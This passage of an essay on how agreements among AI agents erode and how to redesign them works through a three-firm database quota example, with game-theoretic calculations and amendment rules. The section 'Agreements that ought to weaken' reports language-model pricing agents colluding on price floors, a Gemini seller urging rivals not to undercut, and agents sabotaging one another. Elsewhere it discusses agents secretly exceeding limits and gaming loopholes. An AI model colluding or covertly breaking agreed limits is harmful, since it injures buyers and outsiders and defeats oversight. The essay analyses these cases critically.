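Suppose a day without the limit is usually worth 3 to Alder, but 20 during a rare rush, and Birch and Cedar together lose 8 each time Alder takes one. If Alder must pay them 10 to leave the agreement for a day, it stays on ordinary days and leaves during a rush. It then gains 10 after paying, and the other two end up 2 better off. At a price of 2, Alder would leave every day, and the others would lose 6 each time. At a price of 25, it would never leave openly, though it might be tempted to exceed the limit in secret.

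Sandholm and Lesser also showed how parties can act strategically under such a contract. Suppose Alder and Birch would each gain 20 if their contract ended. They decide at the same time whether to withdraw. A party that withdraws alone pays the other 10, and if both withdraw, neither pays. If Birch withdraws with probability b, Alder's expected gain is 20 − 10(1 − b) from withdrawing and 30b from waiting, so Alder does better by waiting when b is above one-half. Each may therefore wait for the other to withdraw and pay, and the contract can survive although neither wants it. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser found that levelled contracts can leave both parties better off than fully binding ones.

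A price can also weaken the norm behind a rule. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had come to see extra time as something they could buy. If Alder pays to exceed the limit every week, the firms should ask whether they are now selling extra requests.

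### Checking that both sides see the same commitment

A debtor can't reliably keep a commitment that only the creditor knows about. In 2009, Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh defined two agents' views as aligned if the debtor concludes that a commitment holds whenever the creditor does. The reverse isn't necessary, because a debtor that thinks it owes more than it does causes the creditor no trouble.

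Agents can lose alignment even when they are honest. Alder offers to keep to 30 if Birch accepts the same limit, and Birch accepts, but its message is delayed. Birch now considers Alder bound, while Alder still thinks it can withdraw the offer. Chopra and Singh's remedy is for the creditor to tell the debtor when the condition has been met, and for the debtor to tell the creditor when it has delivered the result.

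Language-model agents could run a similar check on what their commitments mean. Each week, the creditor and debtor of each of the six commitments would separately judge the same 20 test cases, such as a port closure or a batch of late routine queries. Any case that the creditor judges a violation and the debtor doesn't would reveal a disagreement before it causes a dispute. A shared list of commitments helps less if nobody checks the entries. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the nearest test with language-model agents, the ledger reduced some errors but also recorded invalid cancellations as releases.

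Alignment among agents doesn't protect against drift that affects all of them. Once all three agents accept same-day deadlines as urgent, their answers match, so the firms can detect the change only by comparing those answers with the ones from the first day.

### Letting a group change its rules

Some agreements weaken because they no longer fit the circumstances. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource and can revise their norm every round. The agents aren't told how their harvest affects their long-run payoff, so they have to infer it from what happens to them and to others. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they can imitate more successful agents. At the end of a round, each agent proposes a norm in plain language,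 the group votes, and the software sends everyone the exact wording of the winning proposal.

The resource in this simulation grows back at a rate that depends on how much is left, which shows why a fixed limit can fail. If R is the remaining stock, K the most the lake can hold and r the growth rate, the stock grows in each round by

r × R × (1 − R/K).

With a growth rate (r) of 0.3 and a carrying capacity (K) of 100, a fish stock of 50 grows by 7.5 and a stock of 20 by only 4.8. Ten agents that agreed to catch 0.75 each when the stock was 50 would be overfishing if it fell to 20, even if all of them complied.

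Open revision also needs enforcement. When Gupta and colleagues ran the simulation with simple rule-following agents, cooperation faded after they switched off punishment in round 15. With language models, groups differed systematically by model in how well they formed norms and sustained cooperation. Language-model agents also judge compliance in words rather than by a numerical test, so the meaning of a norm could change between votes.

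For numerical proposals, the simpler agents take the median, which limits the influence of an extreme demand. If Alder proposes 60 and the others propose 30 and 32, the median is 32, while the average would be about 41.

Agents may not write the most effective rules for themselves. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of producing a constitution for a group of agents. In deliberation, six agents started with no rules and could propose amendments every ten turns, adopting them by majority vote. In evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrote a constitution, and a search procedure kept the versions that scored best in simulations. The researchers then imposed the winning version, which the agents could not amend.

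The evolved rules did better in a resource-gathering game and a public goods game, but neither method helped in a trading game. The researchers then changed the multiplier in the public goods game, in which each of the six agents could contribute up to 10 tokens a round. If all six contribute the full 10, each gets back 15 tokens with a multiplier of 1.5 but only 7.5 with a multiplier of 0.75, so in the second case everyone does better by keeping the 10. The table shows a score that combines productivity, survival and harm.

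| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved constitution required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who gave less. In a small example of policy drift, they kept doing so even when a new multiplier meant that it made everyone poorer. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and adapt.

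Niranjani and colleagues also report that no agent proposed punishment in 30 deliberation runs, and they suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. The claim that no agent proposed punishment is too broad, because their examples of deliberated rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions. Apparently, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. All the agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the reluctance may come from its training.

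The evolved rules were also more specific. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), who developed the search method, found in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* that instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249 in the resource-gathering game, while evolved rules such as "deposit resources immediately" scored 0.556. Specificity explains only part of this difference, because the search had 30 rounds to improve the same score that the researchers used to judge it.

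### How hard amendment should be

A rule offers little protection if agents can change it at any moment, but it will eventually produce bad results if they can never change it. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) treats the difficulty of changing a rule as a design choice. Designers can entrench a rule by requiring a more demanding procedure to amend it than ordinary rule changes need, and they have to decide which rules to entrench and how strongly. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test an answer.

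Suppose each of the three firms independently votes for a harmful amendment 20% of the time and for a useful one 90% of the time.

| Procedure | Chance of adopting a harmful amendment | Chance of adopting a useful amendment |
|---|---|---|
| One majority vote | 10% | 97% |
| One unanimous vote | 0.8% | 73% |
| Two majority votes, some time apart | 1.1% | 94% |

Requiring two separate majority votes protects an agreement nearly as well as requiring unanimity and blocks far fewer useful changes. This works only if the firms reconsider the change before the second vote. If three agents running on the same model cast the votes and read the same argument both times, the second vote adds almost no protection. The firms also have to accept majority voting at the start.

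A rule that is very hard to change can also push a party to look for a way around it, as the whaling moratorium did with Japan. A review date gives such a party a chance to argue openly for change.

Parties must also decide what happens if the review ends without agreement. Alder can remove a limit that expires by default by refusing to renew it, while Cedar can keep an outdated limit that continues by default by refusing to change it. With an expiry date, the firms also know which round is the last, which encourages cheating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and kept the conferences that review it every five years. Continuing the limit by default seems better for the quota too, as long as the firms can change it without unanimous agreement.

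### Agreements that ought to weaken

All of these remedies are meant for agreements that deserve to last. Customers would like to see a price floor, an understanding among sellers not to go below a certain price, collapse. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026), a secondhand account of the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), reports that agents in pricing games coordinated around price floors even without direct communication.

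Other research makes that result less surprising. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in prompt wording affected how high the prices went, and the agents' concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Agents can be more explicit when they can communicate. In a simulated auction described in the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a seller running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told its rivals, "We must stay firm and not undercut."

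A price-fixing agreement harms buyers, and the sellers' payoffs don't show that harm. Suppose two sellers would compete the price down to their cost of 10 and sell 100 units, but they agree on a minimum price of 14, which cuts sales to 80. The sellers gain 320. Buyers lose 320 on the units they still buy and, if demand falls steadily as the price rises, about 40 more on the purchases they give up. Exact records, prompt retaliation and regular reviews would make this agreement last longer, and an experimenter who measured only whether agents kept their word would report an improvement.

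Tewolde therefore recommends asking who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. The quota does fairly well on that test because it keeps the database fast for everyone. It would do worse if the three firms used it to claim the whole capacity of 120 and keep out a fourth firm, or if they extended it to the prices they charge. Some erosion is harmless, such as when agents stop following a rule that no longer serves a purpose. Even then, it is better to repeal the rule openly, so that the parties and anyone else affected can see what has changed.

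### The quota agreement, redrafted

The original agreement was "at most 30 a minute, except for urgent work". A version that uses these remedies might read as follows.

1. Each firm, counting all its agents and contractors together, sends at most 30 ordinary requests in any 60 seconds. One request asks for one price.
2. A request is urgent only if it results from an event that the firm learned of in the past 24 hours, and if keeping to the ordinary limit would make goods miss a departure. The three firms together send at most 30 urgent requests in any 60 seconds.
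3. Before its first urgent request, an agent records the event, the number of requests it needs and the expected finishing time in a shared log.
4. Whenever an agent sends requests, its software shows it this agreement and the attached test cases word for word. A new reading counts only after all three firms have compared it with those cases and accepted it in writing.
5. Each firm names one person who can release another firm from what it owes to the first. A release must state when it ends.
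6. Every Monday, software compares each firm's ordinary requests with the limit in clause 1, never with the previous week's total. The agents also judge the test cases again, and the software compares their answers with those from the first day.
7. A firm that announces an excess in advance gives up 1.5 requests the next day for each extra one, and the extra requests count towards the 30 in clause 2. For an unannounced excess, it gives up four.
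8. The firms review the agreement every three months, and within a week if the database's capacity or number of users changes. Two majority votes a week apart can change the limit in clause 1. Any other change needs all three firms. The agreement stays in force until they change it.
9. The firms show the agreement to the database's operator. It covers request rates and nothing else.

| Clause | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
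|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different ways of counting, extra copies, bundled requests | A firm buys prices through another company |
| 2 | A widening or self-made "urgent" | Agents misjudge what will miss a departure |
| 3 | Excuses that nobody can check | A firm invents an event |
| 4 | Lost clauses, copying errors, silent reinterpretation | Agents on the same model all recommend a bad reading |
| 5 | Releases from the wrong person | Somebody impersonates the right one |
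| 6 | Creeping tolerance, shared drift | A week is long enough for 300,000 requests from each firm |
| 7 | Breaches that pay | A firm that is about to leave has little to lose |
| 8 | Outdated limits, hidden amendment | Two firms vote away the spare capacity |
| 9 | Harm to outsiders | The operator ignores its smaller customers |

The port closure shows how the new definition works. At 30 a minute, Birch can reprice 600 shipments in 20 minutes if it postpones its other queries, so it would need the exception only if it started after 11:40. The first version of the agreement did not require anyone to do that calculation. Alder's 200 routine queries, held back until an hour before the Friday deadline, would not count as urgent because Alder had known about them for more than a day.

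Clause 7 gives a firm a reason to announce an excess. If the others catch a hidden excess with probability q, a firm loses 4q requests on average by hiding it and 1.5 by announcing it, so it loses fewer by announcing when q is above 0.375. The log and the narrower definition should both raise q, and drills would show whether they have.

The definition still has a gap. A customer's order is an event, so Alder could encourage customers to place routine orders at the last moment, and those orders would qualify. The firms could exclude orders, but then a hospital's sudden order for medicine would not qualify either. The cap in clause 2 limits any such abuse to the 30 requests a minute set aside for emergencies, but it also slows down a firm with a larger emergency.

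The redraft is also more than 30 times as long as the original, and the agents must read it every time they send requests. The extra text gives them more to misapply and more places to look for a loophole. For three firms that trust one another and seldom reach the limit, the first three clauses and a review date may be enough.
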